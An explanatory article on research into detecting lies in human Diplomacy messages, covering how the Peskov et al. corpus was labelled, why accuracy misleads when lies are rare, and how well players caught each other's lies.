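# Detecting lies in human Diplomacy messages

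## What is Diplomacy, and why do researchers study lying in it?

Diplomacy is a board game of war and negotiation for seven players. Allan B. Calhamer created it in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. Each player runs one country in Europe before the First World War. Most of the game is private conversation, in which players offer each other help and agree how to divide territory that neither of them holds yet. Each player then decides alone whether to do what they said. The rules allow lying, and good players are proud of doing it well. Since 2015, computational linguists have been collecting messages from online games to find out whether people or programs can pick out the lies.

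The seven countries are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. On the map, 34 provinces are supply centres, and a country can keep one army or fleet on the board for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the other countries with three. A country takes another centre by having a unit there at the end of an autumn turn, and it wins outright when it controls 18. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start, and all armies and fleets are equally strong.

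Each turn begins with talk. Players around a table get 15 minutes (30 before the first turn), but online players get much longer. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) reports that a season, which is one half-year turn, lasts nine days on average. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at once, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally has kept a promise before committing their own armies. Agreements, even written and signed ones, "do not bind a player".

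Promises matter in Diplomacy because of an order called support. Each army has a strength of one, and a tie leaves the defender in place, so an army attacking another without support fails. A neighbouring unit can give up its own move to support the attacker or the defender, which adds one to that side's strength. The stronger side wins. A player seldom has enough units in the right places, so the support very often has to come from another country. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) write in *It Takes Two to Lie* that no player can win without forming alliances.

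### How a false promise takes a province

Suppose Germany has armies in Burgundy and neighboring Munich. France has armies in Marseilles and Gascony, which both border Burgundy, and Germany expects an attack. England has an army in Belgium, on Burgundy's northern border, and writes to Germany, "I'll support you in Burgundy, so use Munich for something else." Germany believes this and sends the Munich army to Tyrolia. France orders Marseilles into Burgundy with support from Gascony.

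| What the players order | French attack | German defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England supports Burgundy as promised | 2 | 2 | Germany keeps Burgundy |
| Germany doubts England and supports Burgundy from Munich | 2 | 2 | Germany keeps Burgundy |
| Germany trusts England, and England orders Belgium to do something else | 2 | 1 | France takes Burgundy |

In the last case, the German army in Burgundy has to retreat or leave the board. England's lie led Germany to use its unit in Munich for something else when that unit could have helped hold Burgundy, but it did not strengthen the French attack itself.

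*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a lie about a move. France believes a message that Italy will move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. Italy does not, and France loses Burgundy to Germany and then the supply centre Marseilles. Had France recognised the lie, it could have defended Burgundy and kept an army it had to disband.

### What other collections of lies lack

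In many studies of deception, people lie because the researchers asked them to. The best-known example is a set of fake hotel reviews. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a review while imagining that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a glowing review that seemed to come from a guest. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Their best program told the two kinds apart with nearly 90% accuracy. Three student judges scored between 53% and 62% on a sample of 160 reviews, where guessing would give 50%.

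That result is solid for fake hotel reviews, but the liars and the honest writers were different people doing different jobs, and a program can do well on such data by learning what an invented hotel stay sounds like. Ott and colleagues found that the fakes resembled imaginative writing. The workers also had no relationship with their readers and never had to write again to someone they had just fooled. Interview studies come closer to conversation, but Peskov and colleagues object that the participants lie because a researcher told them to, usually over a single exchange and a few follow-up questions.

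Party games such as Mafia give people a reason to lie, but the rules decide who lies. A few players secretly receive the role of mafioso and try to avoid exposure, while the rest try to find them. *CSP4SDG* (2025) describes a widely used set of 44 such games, with four to ten players in each and logs of what they said. Individual messages in the logs aren't labelled as truthful or deceptive. To train lie detectors on them, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, therefore labelled everything a mafioso said as deceptive, including greetings and accurate statements about how somebody voted.

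Peskov and colleagues made this complaint about role-based games in 2020, and it fits some newer data less well. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, the good side also has reasons to lie, and Clay and colleagues tested their detectors on 20 Avalon games in which each message has a label. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) covers 2,360 utterances from One Night Ultimate Werewolf. A language model labelled each statement by comparing it with the rules, the players' roles and the recorded secret actions. This kind of check can show that a statement was false, but it is harder to tell from outside whether the speaker knew that. Clay and colleagues admit that they struggled to label Avalon messages correctly themselves.

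Diplomacy doesn't assign anyone the role of liar. Players can lie to one neighbour while being honest with another, or be honest with the same neighbour at some times and not others. The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* page reproduces an example from a corpus in which players marked their own lies as they sent them. Russia and Turkey exchanged eleven messages over five game years. In spring 1901, Russia proposed an alliance and then agreed to keep the Black Sea free of fleets. Russia marked both messages as lies, but Turkey believed them. Russia marked all its later messages as truthful, including a warning about an Italian landing and some advice on defending Constantinople. By autumn 1902, Russia had a fleet in the Black Sea, and Turkey politely asked for its withdrawal. By autumn 1905, Russia had seven supply centres and Turkey had none, and Russia apologised for the "stabbing", the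 players' word for turning on an ally.

A detector that labeled every message from Russia a lie would be wrong about most of them. It would also miss how the deception worked. Russia lied twice early on, then sent a long run of honest and even useful messages.

The game also leaves a record of what players did after negotiating. Orders follow a fixed format, so a program can identify who supported whom and who attacked whom each season and compare that with what the players had promised. Negotiations outside games rarely leave such a complete record, and the real lies that survive in writing, such as perjury or fraudsters' emails, raise privacy problems. Wongkamjan and colleagues add that it is far easier to measure whether a detector is improving in a closed world with fixed rules and a known goal.

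### Lies, misleading truths, broken commitments and betrayals

People who write about Diplomacy tend to use "lie", "stab" and "betrayal" loosely. The differences between these terms affect what a corpus can show, and the Burgundy example illustrates them.

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe is false and intend the other person to believe it. Whether a message is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions. England would still have lied if Germany had seen through its message, but not if England had misread the map and passed on a false report in good faith.

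Promises fit this definition awkwardly because they concern the future. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, argues that a promise is a lie only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that they won't. The philosopher J. L. Austin had written that an insincere promise was deceitful and wrong but not a lie, though Marsili notes that Austin's later lectures point the other way. Marsili's account is more useful for Diplomacy, where so much of the talk is about next season's orders. Under his account, England's promise is a lie when it is written, whatever England later does with the army in Belgium.

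Suppose England had written only "My army in Belgium borders Burgundy, and France worries me too." Both statements are true, but Germany will probably infer an offer of support, and England may be counting on that. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter. The traditional definition of lying excludes palters, although some philosophers would call any statement made to deceive a lie. Peskov and colleagues defined deception broadly, including strategic omissions and asking players to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth with falsehood.

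A broken commitment is a promised order that the player did not give. The orders alone can't show what the player intended when writing the message. England might sincerely promise Germany support on Monday, then get a better offer from France on Thursday and order the Belgian army elsewhere. Germany still loses Burgundy, and the orders are the same as if England had been lying from the start. England might also promise support while planning to abandon Germany, then change its mind and send the support. In that case, the message was a lie even though England kept the commitment.

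Betrayal is a hostile move against a player who had been treated as an ally. It doesn't require a lie, since a player can attack a friend without having said anything. Niculae and colleagues defined betrayal with a rule that a program can apply. Two players count as friends once they have supported each other in at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts over at least three seasons. A betrayal occurs when such a friendship ends in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. By that rule, England's failure to support Burgundy is not a betrayal, because withholding support is not a hostile act, whereas supporting the French attack would have been.

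Niculae and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the categories overlap. Germany offers its ally Austria a joint plan against Turkey, and Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria then invades Germany, which is both a betrayal and a broken commitment. Austria's reply was probably insincere, but the researchers had only the messages and the orders, with no record from Austria of what it had meant.

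### How to score a detector when lies are rare

Players lie less than the game's reputation suggests. In Peskov and colleagues' corpus, senders marked fewer than 5% of messages as lies. With a base rate this low, accuracy, the most familiar measure of success, is nearly useless, because a detector that labels every message truthful would be right more than 95% of the time.

If 50 out of 1,000 messages are lies, a program that labels every message true is 95% accurate but detects none of the lies.

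Two other measures look at the lies directly. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and recall is the share of the lies that the program flags. Either is easy to push up at the other's expense: a program that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags a single blatant lie has perfect precision. Researchers therefore combine the two in the lie F1, their harmonic mean:

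lie F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a program has to do reasonably well on both to get a high F1. The same calculation for truthful messages gives a second F1, and the macro F1 is the plain average of the two. Papers usually multiply all of these scores by 100.

For the program that always answers "true", the lie F1 is 0. On truthful messages its precision is 95% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 97.4. The macro F1 is the average of 0 and 97.4, or about 49. Here it is beside three other programs on the same 1,000 messages:

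| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 95% | nothing flagged | 0% | 0 | 49 |
| Always answers "lie" | 5% | 5% | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 5% | 50% | 9 | 37 |
| Flags 60 messages, 20 of them lies | 93% | 33% | 40% | 36 | 66 |

The last program is the only useful one, even though its accuracy is lower than that of the program that never flags a lie. A detector can score a macro F1 near 50 without finding a single lie. At this base rate, flipping a coin earns a lie F1 of about 9.

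Clay and colleagues had this problem with their Avalon games, where 82% of messages were truthful. Several of their trained programs answered "true" every time and scored 82% accuracy. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of truths and the share of lies that a program gets right, was about 50%, which is what random guessing would score. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the earlier conversation, its accuracy rose from 38% to 70%, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from answering "true" more often.

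Base rates also make it risky to compare scores from different kinds of data. The program in the table's last row catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags about 4% of truths. If it were run on 500 lies and 500 truths, the even split used in Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, it would flag about 200 lies and 21 truths at those same rates. Its precision would rise from 33% to about 90%, even though it would be no better at telling lies from truths.

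## How were players' messages labelled as lies, and what do the labels mean?

Only the sender of a Diplomacy message knows whether it is a lie, so Peskov and colleagues asked the sender about every message. Their players submitted orders on Backstabbr, a website that runs Diplomacy games, and talked on Discord, a messaging app that the online Diplomacy community already used. They sent their messages to a bot, which held each one until the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie, and then delivered it. The receiver marked whether it seemed truthful or a lie. The bot also copied the state of the game from Backstabbr, so each message has a record of how many supply centres the sender's and receiver's countries had at the time.

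Asking players whether a message is a lie as they send it avoids relying on their memory. A player who has since attacked an ally might misremember an old promise as a lie, or as sincere. Researchers had already used this method with ordinary text messages. *What Words Do We Use to Lie?* (2017) draws on a week of texts from people whose messaging app asked them, as they sent each one, whether it was deceptive. Of 1,703 conversations, 351 contained at least one lie. The Diplomacy corpus also records whether the receiver thought a message was a lie. Velutharambath and Klinger (2023), who merged 14 English deception datasets in *UNIDECOR*, say this second label distinguishes the Diplomacy data from the others.

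### What counted as a lie

Peskov and colleagues gave players a definition that Frederick Siegler had published in 1966: typically, someone who lies says what they know to be false "in an attempt to deceive the listener". Players then had to answer yes or no for every message. Earlier studies had found that people dislike calling their own statements lies and would rather admit to degrees of deception. The researchers still allowed only two answers because their labellers were players in the middle of a game, not trained annotators, and the usual advice for such work is to make the task as simple as possible.

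A partly false message counted as a lie because the true parts may be there to disguise the false one. The label applies to the whole message, so the data don't show which sentence was false. Three paragraphs of honest analysis with one false promise get the same label as the false promise alone.

Misleading truths are harder to classify because the researchers counted strategic omissions as deception, but the definition they gave players, Siegler's, covers only false statements. England's true but misleading remark about its army in Belgium would be truthful under Siegler's definition but a lie under the researchers' broader idea of deception.

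Some players probably took the broader view that half-truths count as lies. When the researchers asked them what a lie looks like, they mentioned evasiveness, over-qualification, shorter messages and made-up hypothetical scenarios. The player for Germany told Italy that claiming never to have lied was starting to sound like code for using "careful wording and half-truths to deceive you". But two players could easily have sent the same half-truth and labelled it differently, and we can't tell from the labels alone how often that happened.

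### Who played, and for how much

The players ranged from committed beginners to top-ranked competitors and tournament veterans who had played over 100 games, and the average player had played more than 50. About 80% were male and 95% spoke English as their main language. They were aged 18 to 64, and the average player was between 20 and 35. Before the study, the average player rated themselves as better than average at lying.

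Peskov (2022) adds in the doctoral dissertation *Gathering Language Data Using Experts* that the researchers recruited players from online forums, in-person tournaments and board game clubs. They asked whether people knew the rules but gave no entry test. Some experienced players helped design the interface and settle on a definition of lying that suited the game.

People already play Diplomacy for free, but a game could last a month. The researchers wanted to pay enough to keep players from quitting, without changing how they played. Each player received $10 for starting and at least $40 for finishing. The winner received $24, which divides evenly when several survivors agree to a draw, as they usually do. Another $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the receiver believed. According to Peskov, nobody dropped out. The researchers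 invited good players back for more games and left out a handful who had not taken the task seriously enough.

### What the files contain

The corpus holds 17,289 messages from 12 games. Seven countries make 21 possible pairs, so there are 252 conversations, and each line of the data files is one pair's whole conversation from first message to last. The fullest description of the fields is in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, on a site where researchers share data. (The title seems to be left over from another dataset, but the contents are the Diplomacy corpus.)

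| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `messages` | The text, from one word to several paragraphs |
| `speakers`, `receivers` | The countries writing and reading |
| `sender_labels` | "True" for truthful, "false" for a lie |
| `receiver_labels` | The same, or "NOANNOTATION" if the receiver gave no label |
| `game_score` | The sender's supply centres |
| `game_score_delta` | The score gap: the sender's supply centres minus the receiver's |
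| `seasons`, `years` | The turn in which the sender wrote the message |
| `absolute_message_index`, `relative_message_index` | The message's place in the whole game and in that conversation |
| `players`, `game_id` | The pair of countries and the game |

The label "true" in these files means that the message is truthful. *PU-Lie* (2025), a paper on a lie detector trained on the corpus, wrongly describes "true" as meaning a lie. Taken literally, that description would make about 95% of the messages lies, but the paper reports that only about 4.5% are deceptive, so the mistake may be confined to the description.

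Receiver labels are missing for fewer than 10% of messages. In the conversation between Russia and Turkey on the University of Maryland's page, Turkey labelled every message it received except the last, in which Russia apologised for the stabbing. A few messages are missing altogether. Early in one game, Italy sent Germany a proposal for a joint surprise attack on France. The message was so long that it crashed a test version of the bot. The researchers pasted it back into a printed transcript of the conversation, but it isn't in the dataset, so a program trained on the data gets the players' discussion of the plan without the plan itself.

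Published counts of the lies differ slightly. Wongkamjan and colleagues give 842 in their 2025 paper, although their categories of lies add up to only 824. Velutharambath and Klinger, who used a copy from the software toolkit ConvoKit, count 887. Lies make up about 5% of messages by either count, the lowest rate among the 14 datasets in Velutharambath and Klinger's collection. Because the counts differ, it makes sense to count the lies in one's own copy before trying to reproduce a published score.

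### Why the test games matter so much

Peskov and colleagues divided the corpus by game, using nine games to train their programs, one to adjust settings, and two for the final test. This prevented a program from learning about a particular alliance from some of its messages and then being tested on others from the same conversation.

With so few games, the parts of the dataset can differ a lot. Lies are almost twice as common in the test messages labelled by both sender and receiver as in the training games.

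| Part of the corpus | Games | Messages | Marked lies | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 13,132 | 591 | 4.5% |
| Test, messages with both labels | 2 | 2,475 | 207 | 8.4% |
| Whole corpus, by the lower count | 12 | 17,289 | 842 | 4.9% |

This may be due only to chance in which games ended up in the test, because how much people lie depends on who is playing and how the game develops. In the game that Peskov and colleagues describe in most detail, an unusually deceptive Italy helped raise the share of messages marked as lies to 8%.

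This difference makes lie F1 scores on the training games and the test messages hard to compare. A program that flips a coin for each message would score about 8 on the training games and about 14 on the test messages. The test set also has only 207 lies, so catching ten more raises recall by nearly five percentage points. All 207 come from two games, so one or two prolific liars could account for many of them.

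### The four outcomes

Two people each give a message a yes-or-no label, so there are four possible outcomes, and Peskov and colleagues named each one. One is called "Cassandra", after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

| | Receiver marks it truthful | Receiver marks it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender marks it truthful** | *Straightforward*: "Just checking in, letting you know the embassy is open" | *Cassandra*: "I literally will not message anyone else until you and I have a plan." |
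| **Sender marks it a lie** | *Deceived*: "You, sir, are a terrific ally." | *Caught*: "I sincerely wanted to work something out with you last turn" |

Most messages are classed as Straightforward, and most lies as Deceived. In the training games, receivers marked 566 messages as lies and senders marked 591, but they seldom marked the same ones.

The examples also show how hard it is to tell from a message whether it is a lie. The Cassandra message sounds like a desperate exaggeration but was sincere. The Deceived message is flattery, which no order on the board could prove false. Only the sender could identify it as a lie, and that is the main advantage of this corpus over one built from orders alone. Italy protested to Germany, "If I were lying to you, I'd smile and say 'that sounds great.'" Italy marked this message as a lie, but Germany believed it.

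Receiver labels need more caution, because players sometimes used them for things other than real suspicion. At the start of the same conversation, Germany excused a slow reply by saying that it had been away doing German things, perhaps brewing lagers. Italy replied that it would take this literally and "say thumbs down even though I don't think you meant it deceptively". Later, Italy told Germany, "You are my favorite." Germany answered that it had marked this as a lie because Austria was obviously the favourite. If the senders marked such jokes as truthful, the corpus records them as Cassandra messages, as if the receiver had disbelieved an important truth. There may not be many of these, but receivers marked only a few hundred messages as lies in total.

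### What a sender label does and doesn't record

A sender label records whether the player meant to lie when sending the message. A promise from England to Germany would therefore be labelled truthful if England meant it and a lie if England didn't, whether or not England later kept it.

Labels based on the sender's intent suit a researcher studying lying, but they are less useful to a player deciding whether to trust an ally. Even a detector that matched every sender label would not flag a promise that the sender meant when making it but later broke.

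One deception can also produce several marked lies, because people on Discord tend to split a thought across messages and each message gets its own label. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Russia tells Turkey that it will probably move its Moscow army to Warsaw. A second message adds that another army will go from Ukraine to Galicia and asks, "Could you support me there?" Russia marked both messages as lies, although they are parts of one false plan and the question in the second isn't strictly true or false.

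A player can also tell the same lie to several people. In 1907, the deceptive Italy told each of the other surviving players separately that it wanted a draw. They believed it, and Italy then resumed its attacks. Largely because of this scheme, that year had more lies than any other in the game. The 842 lies therefore represent fewer than 842 separate schemes.

### How an expert's labels compared

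The closest evidence on how far an experienced player would agree with these labels comes from different games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between people and CICERO, a program built by Meta that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. They too asked the human players to label every message they sent. An appendix compares the players' labels from four of these games with an expert's labels for the same messages.

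| 1,611 messages sent by people | Expert: lie | Expert: not a lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: lie** | 3 | 72 |
| **Player: not a lie** | 13 | 1,523 |

The players and the expert agree on 95% of messages, but only because both label nearly all of them honest. The players marked 75 messages as lies and the expert marked 16, but only three messages were marked by both. If the expert had picked 16 messages at random, we would expect about one to match.

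Receivers' labels agreed no better with the expert's. Of the 1,868 messages that people received, they suspected 289 of being lies and the expert judged 12 to be lies, with only five messages in both groups.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players' labels are "not always correct" and give two examples. In the first, Germany asks France whether they can keep Burgundy clear. France agrees, marks its reply as truthful, and then moves into Burgundy. In the second, England tells Germany, "Yeah I am holding London," marks the message as truthful, and then sends the London army to Edinburgh.

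These examples don't establish that the labels are wrong. France may have meant to stay out of Burgundy and changed its mind before the end of the turn, in which case "truthful" was the right label. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that players are sometimes honest and decide later to break their word. France may also have been lying and either pressed the wrong button or didn't want to admit it, but its orders would be the same in each case.

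The 72 lies that only the players marked may have a similar explanation. The same appendix reports that people often lied about relationships, for instance by welcoming an alliance they didn't intend to join. Such a lie may not show in the next set of orders, so an expert can only guess at what the sender knows. Some of the 72 could also be mild cases, because these players had a looser definition of lying than the 2020 players. It included hedging about an alliance and anything else that felt deceptive to them.

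So the check is fairly strong evidence that an outsider can't reconstruct players' labels, which is a problem for any lie detector because it is also an outsider. The check does little to show that players label carelessly.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to the 2020 corpus. The 2024 players had a third option, "neutral", had only ten minutes of negotiation per turn, and knew that some of their opponents were a program. People playing over a month have more time to label each message properly, but also more time to change their minds after making a sincere promise, which would widen the gap between their labels and their actions.

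### Did the labels and the prize change how people lied?

The $10 prize gave players a reason to mark more messages as lies. Receivers believed most of what they read, so marking a borderline message as a lie would probably add to a player's total. The prize depended on how many lies were believed, not on the damage they did, so several small lies counted for more than one that won the game. Italy won the prize in the game with the false offer of a draw, where telling the same lie to several people would have helped.

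Peskov and colleagues saw this risk. They kept the prize small next to the $40 for finishing and watched the games as they happened, and they found that nobody marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies. But a player could still have marked 10%, twice the average, with half of those marked for the sake of the prize, and would have looked just like someone who lied a lot. This seems a minor problem, given the small prize and players who cared enough about the game to spend a month on it, but it would add some honest or harmless messages to those labelled as lies.

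Having to label every message might have changed what players wrote. Someone who has to press "lie" before sending a message may reword it so that it is technically true. But players who are invited to lie and have their successes counted may also lie more than usual. Receivers had a constant reminder that any message might be false, which should have made them more suspicious than players in an ordinary game, yet they believed almost everything.

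Players had the labels in mind during games. When Italy joked about sticking its nose where it didn't belong, Germany replied, "Marked as true." At the end of the game, Italy told Germany it had enjoyed playing together, this time "with the truth detector activated". All twelve games used the bot, so there are no unlabelled games from the same players for comparison. But the researchers did not tell players their findings about the language of lies during data collection, so players could not use them to avoid words associated with lying.

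The pool of players is a more definite limitation. Nearly all spoke English as their main language, most were men, and they had chosen a hobby in which deceiving friends is part of the fun. They are probably more practised at lying than people who lie rarely or feel bad about it.

Some players also appear in more than one game. Twelve games have 84 places, but fewer than 84 people filled them because the researchers invited good players back. The data is split by game, so each conversation is entirely in the training set or the test set, but the same player can appear in both. A program could learn in training that a player with a certain chatty style lies often, then recognise that style in a test game and score well without having learnt anything about lies in general. The fields in the message files identify the country and the game but not the person, so researchers can't use them to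 keep all of one player's messages in the same set.

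## How well do players spot each other's lies?

Receivers labelled messages too, so we can score the players as lie detectors on the same two test games that researchers use for their programs. The players caught about one lie in five. Their accuracy over all messages, most of which were truthful, was 88.3%. The usual source for this result, a paper by Peskov and colleagues, mistakenly gives that figure as the share of lies caught ("Humans spot 88.3% of lies"), and Peskov repeats the sentence in the dissertation. The paper's other figures are enough to show the mistake.

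### Rebuilding the players' score

Peskov and colleagues sort the 207 marked lies among the 2,475 test messages by whether the receiver and their best classifier recognised them.

| 207 marked lies | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver caught it** | 10 | 32 |
| **Receiver missed it** | 28 | 137 |

Receivers therefore caught 42 lies and missed 165, a recall of 20%. The paper has no count of their false alarms (truthful messages that they marked as lies), but it does report a lie F1 of 22.5, and we can work backwards from that. In terms of counts,

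lie F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Players caught 42 lies and missed 165. Their F1 score of 0.225 implies about 124 false alarms, because F1 is twice the number of lies caught (84) divided by the sum of that figure, the misses and the false alarms (about 373).

| | Receiver marked it a lie | Receiver marked it truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender marked it a lie** | 42 | 165 | 207 |
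| **Sender marked it truthful** | about 124 | about 2,144 | 2,268 |
| **Total** | about 166 | about 2,309 | 2,475 |

The receivers were right about 42 lies and 2,144 truths, or 88.3% of all messages, which matches the published figure. These counts also give an F1 of 93.7 on truthful messages. The average of that and the F1 of 22.5 on lies is 58.1, which matches the macro F1 that Peskov and colleagues report for people.

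The players' precision is 25%, so three out of four accusations were wrong. Someone who believed every message would have caught no lies but been right 91.6% of the time, more often than the players were. Programs that look for lies in text can also do worse than someone who always gives the same answer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on these programs. It estimates that they average 83.6% accuracy when 90% of the examples belong to one class, while always choosing that class would give 90%.

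Still, the players did better than chance. If they had picked their 166 suspicious messages at random, they would have caught about 14 lies, a third as many as they did.

### Why players believe most of what they read

Receivers judged about 95% of truthful messages correctly but only 20% of lies. The communication researchers Timothy Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack named this pattern the veracity effect in 1999. It happens because people are generally inclined to believe what they are told. Someone who believes nearly every message misses nearly all the lies, so their overall accuracy depends heavily on what share of the messages are lies.

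Levine later developed truth-default theory to explain this tendency. According to the theory, people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it might be a lie. They start to consider it when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive for lying, a story that doesn't fit the facts or a warning from somebody else. Levine argues that this works well for most people because most communication is honest. They get fooled now and then, but they can cooperate without checking everything.

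The theory is hard to apply to Diplomacy because every player has a motive to lie, and the bot prompted receivers to consider deception by asking them about every message. Their labels are better evidence of truth bias, a tendency to answer "truthful" even when asked, than of the theory. But a player clicking through a dozen messages may not have considered the question each time.

Believing most messages is also reasonable on purely statistical grounds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here with odds:

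odds of a lie after a warning sign = odds before × (how often the sign appears in lies ÷ how often it appears in truths)

If 5% of messages are lies, the odds that any given message is a lie are 1 to 19. A phrase four times as common in lies as in truths would be an unusually good clue, but it would raise the odds only to 4 to 19, a 17% chance. The phrase would have to be more than 19 times as common in lies before "lie" became the better guess.

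Lies were more common in the test games, at 8.4% of messages, but players' suspicions were still too weak a clue to identify them reliably. Receivers suspected 20.3% of lies and 5.5% of truths, which made them 3.7 times as likely to suspect a lie as a truth. Of the messages they suspected, 25% were lies, compared with 7% of those they labeled truthful.

A 25% chance of a lie can be worth acting on. If Germany sees that chance when deciding whether to rely on England in Burgundy, it should keep the Munich army nearby if falling for a lie would do more than three times as much harm as needlessly doubting a truth. Germany could still mark England's message as truthful, because the labels record what players thought most likely. A player who believed 95% of messages may therefore still have guarded against lies.

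### Are they better or worse than other people?

The usual estimate is that people correctly tell lies from truths 54% of the time. This figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined the results of 206 papers and reports covering 24,483 judges with no special training or equipment. On average, they correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 short statements by strangers, and nearly all the studies used equal numbers of lies and truths.

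We can't compare that 54% directly with the Diplomacy players' lie F1 of 22.5, because the 54% is an accuracy on an even split of lies and truths, while the F1 comes from messages that are mostly true. To compare them, we can use each group's success rates on truths and lies to calculate what it would score on both mixtures.

| Judges | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Average of the two | Lie F1, even split | Lie F1, Diplomacy test mix |
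|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 14 |
| People in Bond and DePaulo's studies | 61% | 47% | 54% | 51 | 16 |
| Diplomacy receivers | 95% | 20% | 57% | 32 | 22.5 |

The Diplomacy players would have the worst lie F1 if half the messages were lies, because they miss so many, but they would have the best on the real mix of messages, because the laboratory judges would wrongly label nearly 900 truthful messages as lies.

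Bond and DePaulo also report a measure that does not depend on the share of lies or on how readily people make accusations. In their studies, the odds that someone believed a true statement were 1.46 times the odds that they believed a lie. In the reconstructed Diplomacy counts, this ratio is 4.4. By this measure, the players were much better at telling lies from truths than the average laboratory judge, even though they caught a smaller share of the lies.

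Not all of that can be credited to skill. Diplomacy players had weeks to get to know each other, and they could see from the board whether earlier promises had been kept. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the liar and the judge already knew each other, but they found that seeing or hearing a speaker beforehand raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%. Judges who had seen or heard the speaker before also tended to believe them more often.

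Not being able to see or hear the other player may matter less than one would expect, even though people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read transcripts and people who could hear the speaker, with or without video. People who had only silent video did worse than those with transcripts.

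### Which lies get through?

Peskov and colleagues read the test messages to see what the players and the classifier each got right. Players fell for promises of long alliances, extensive apologies and claims that another country was spreading disinformation. One sender wrote, "Long time no see. Sorry for the stab earlier," and proposed working together to stop France so that the survivors could share a draw. The receiver believed this message, but the classifier labeled it a lie.

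Players did better when they could check a claim with someone else. One sender wrote, "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort," and accused Turkey of trying to cause trouble between the two players. The receiver marked the message as a lie, even though players are supposed to fall for this sort of story. That may be because the message denied a particular conversation, which the receiver could ask Turkey about.

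The long exchange between Italy and Germany shows how this kind of checking works. Italy said it was not taking the English Channel. Germany asked whether that was a recent decision, because about an hour earlier France had said it was supporting Italy's move there. Nothing in the earlier messages between Italy and Germany revealed France's statement.

Lies that made specific offers may also have been easier to catch. Five of the ten lies that both the receiver and the classifier recognised contain the word "support", which is rare among the other lies, but five messages are weak evidence at best.

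Players may reject even a good excuse from someone who has already deceived them. In one game, Russia broke two promises, and the other players took its later excuses and apologies for lies. In another, Turkey believed Italy's first assurance that it wouldn't attack, but didn't fall for the lies that followed. So the finding that players miss false apologies probably applies best to senders who haven't yet lost the other players' trust.

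Peskov and colleagues give examples of these kinds of lies but not how often receivers caught each kind. Wongkamjan and colleagues later used keywords to sort the 842 marked lies in the whole corpus. They classed 286 as deceptive moves because the messages contained words such as "support", "attack" or "retreat", 28 as feigned trust or loyalty, 27 as false excuses and 459 as "other". The method is crude, since a promise of lifelong alliance that doesn't use "trust" or "friend" would not count as feigned loyalty. It also doesn't take into account whether the receiver believed the message, so we know roughly what fools players but not which kind of lie fools them most.

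Psychologists have two explanations for why people are so bad at spotting lies. People may rely on the wrong signs, or lies may not give off enough signs to rely on. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations using earlier experiments. The 137 lies that neither the receiver nor the classifier caught are only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the classifier learned from just nine games and could easily have missed signs that were there.

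### What players think of their own skill

Players typically rated themselves better than average at lying and average or better at spotting lies. About four in five lies in the test games worked, so their confidence in their lying looks justified. Their confidence in spotting lies is harder to judge, because they caught few lies but separated lies from truths better than the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies did.

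When players compared their ability to spot lies with the "average", they may have meant the general public or other Diplomacy players. They could be better at it than the general public and still miss each other's lies, because the people lying to them have had just as much practice. The published results are averages over all players, so they don't show whether the most confident players caught more lies than the rest.

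### Is this a fair baseline for a program?

Peskov and colleagues use the players' score as the human standard for their classifiers. The score is a useful record of how well people spotted lies during real games, but they could probably do better if detecting lies were their job.

Receivers labelled messages while negotiating with up to six other players and planning their orders. The payment scheme had a prize for successful lies but none for spotting them, so a receiver lost nothing by clicking "truthful" without thinking. Some of the false alarms may also have been jokes, like Germany's label on "You are my favorite."

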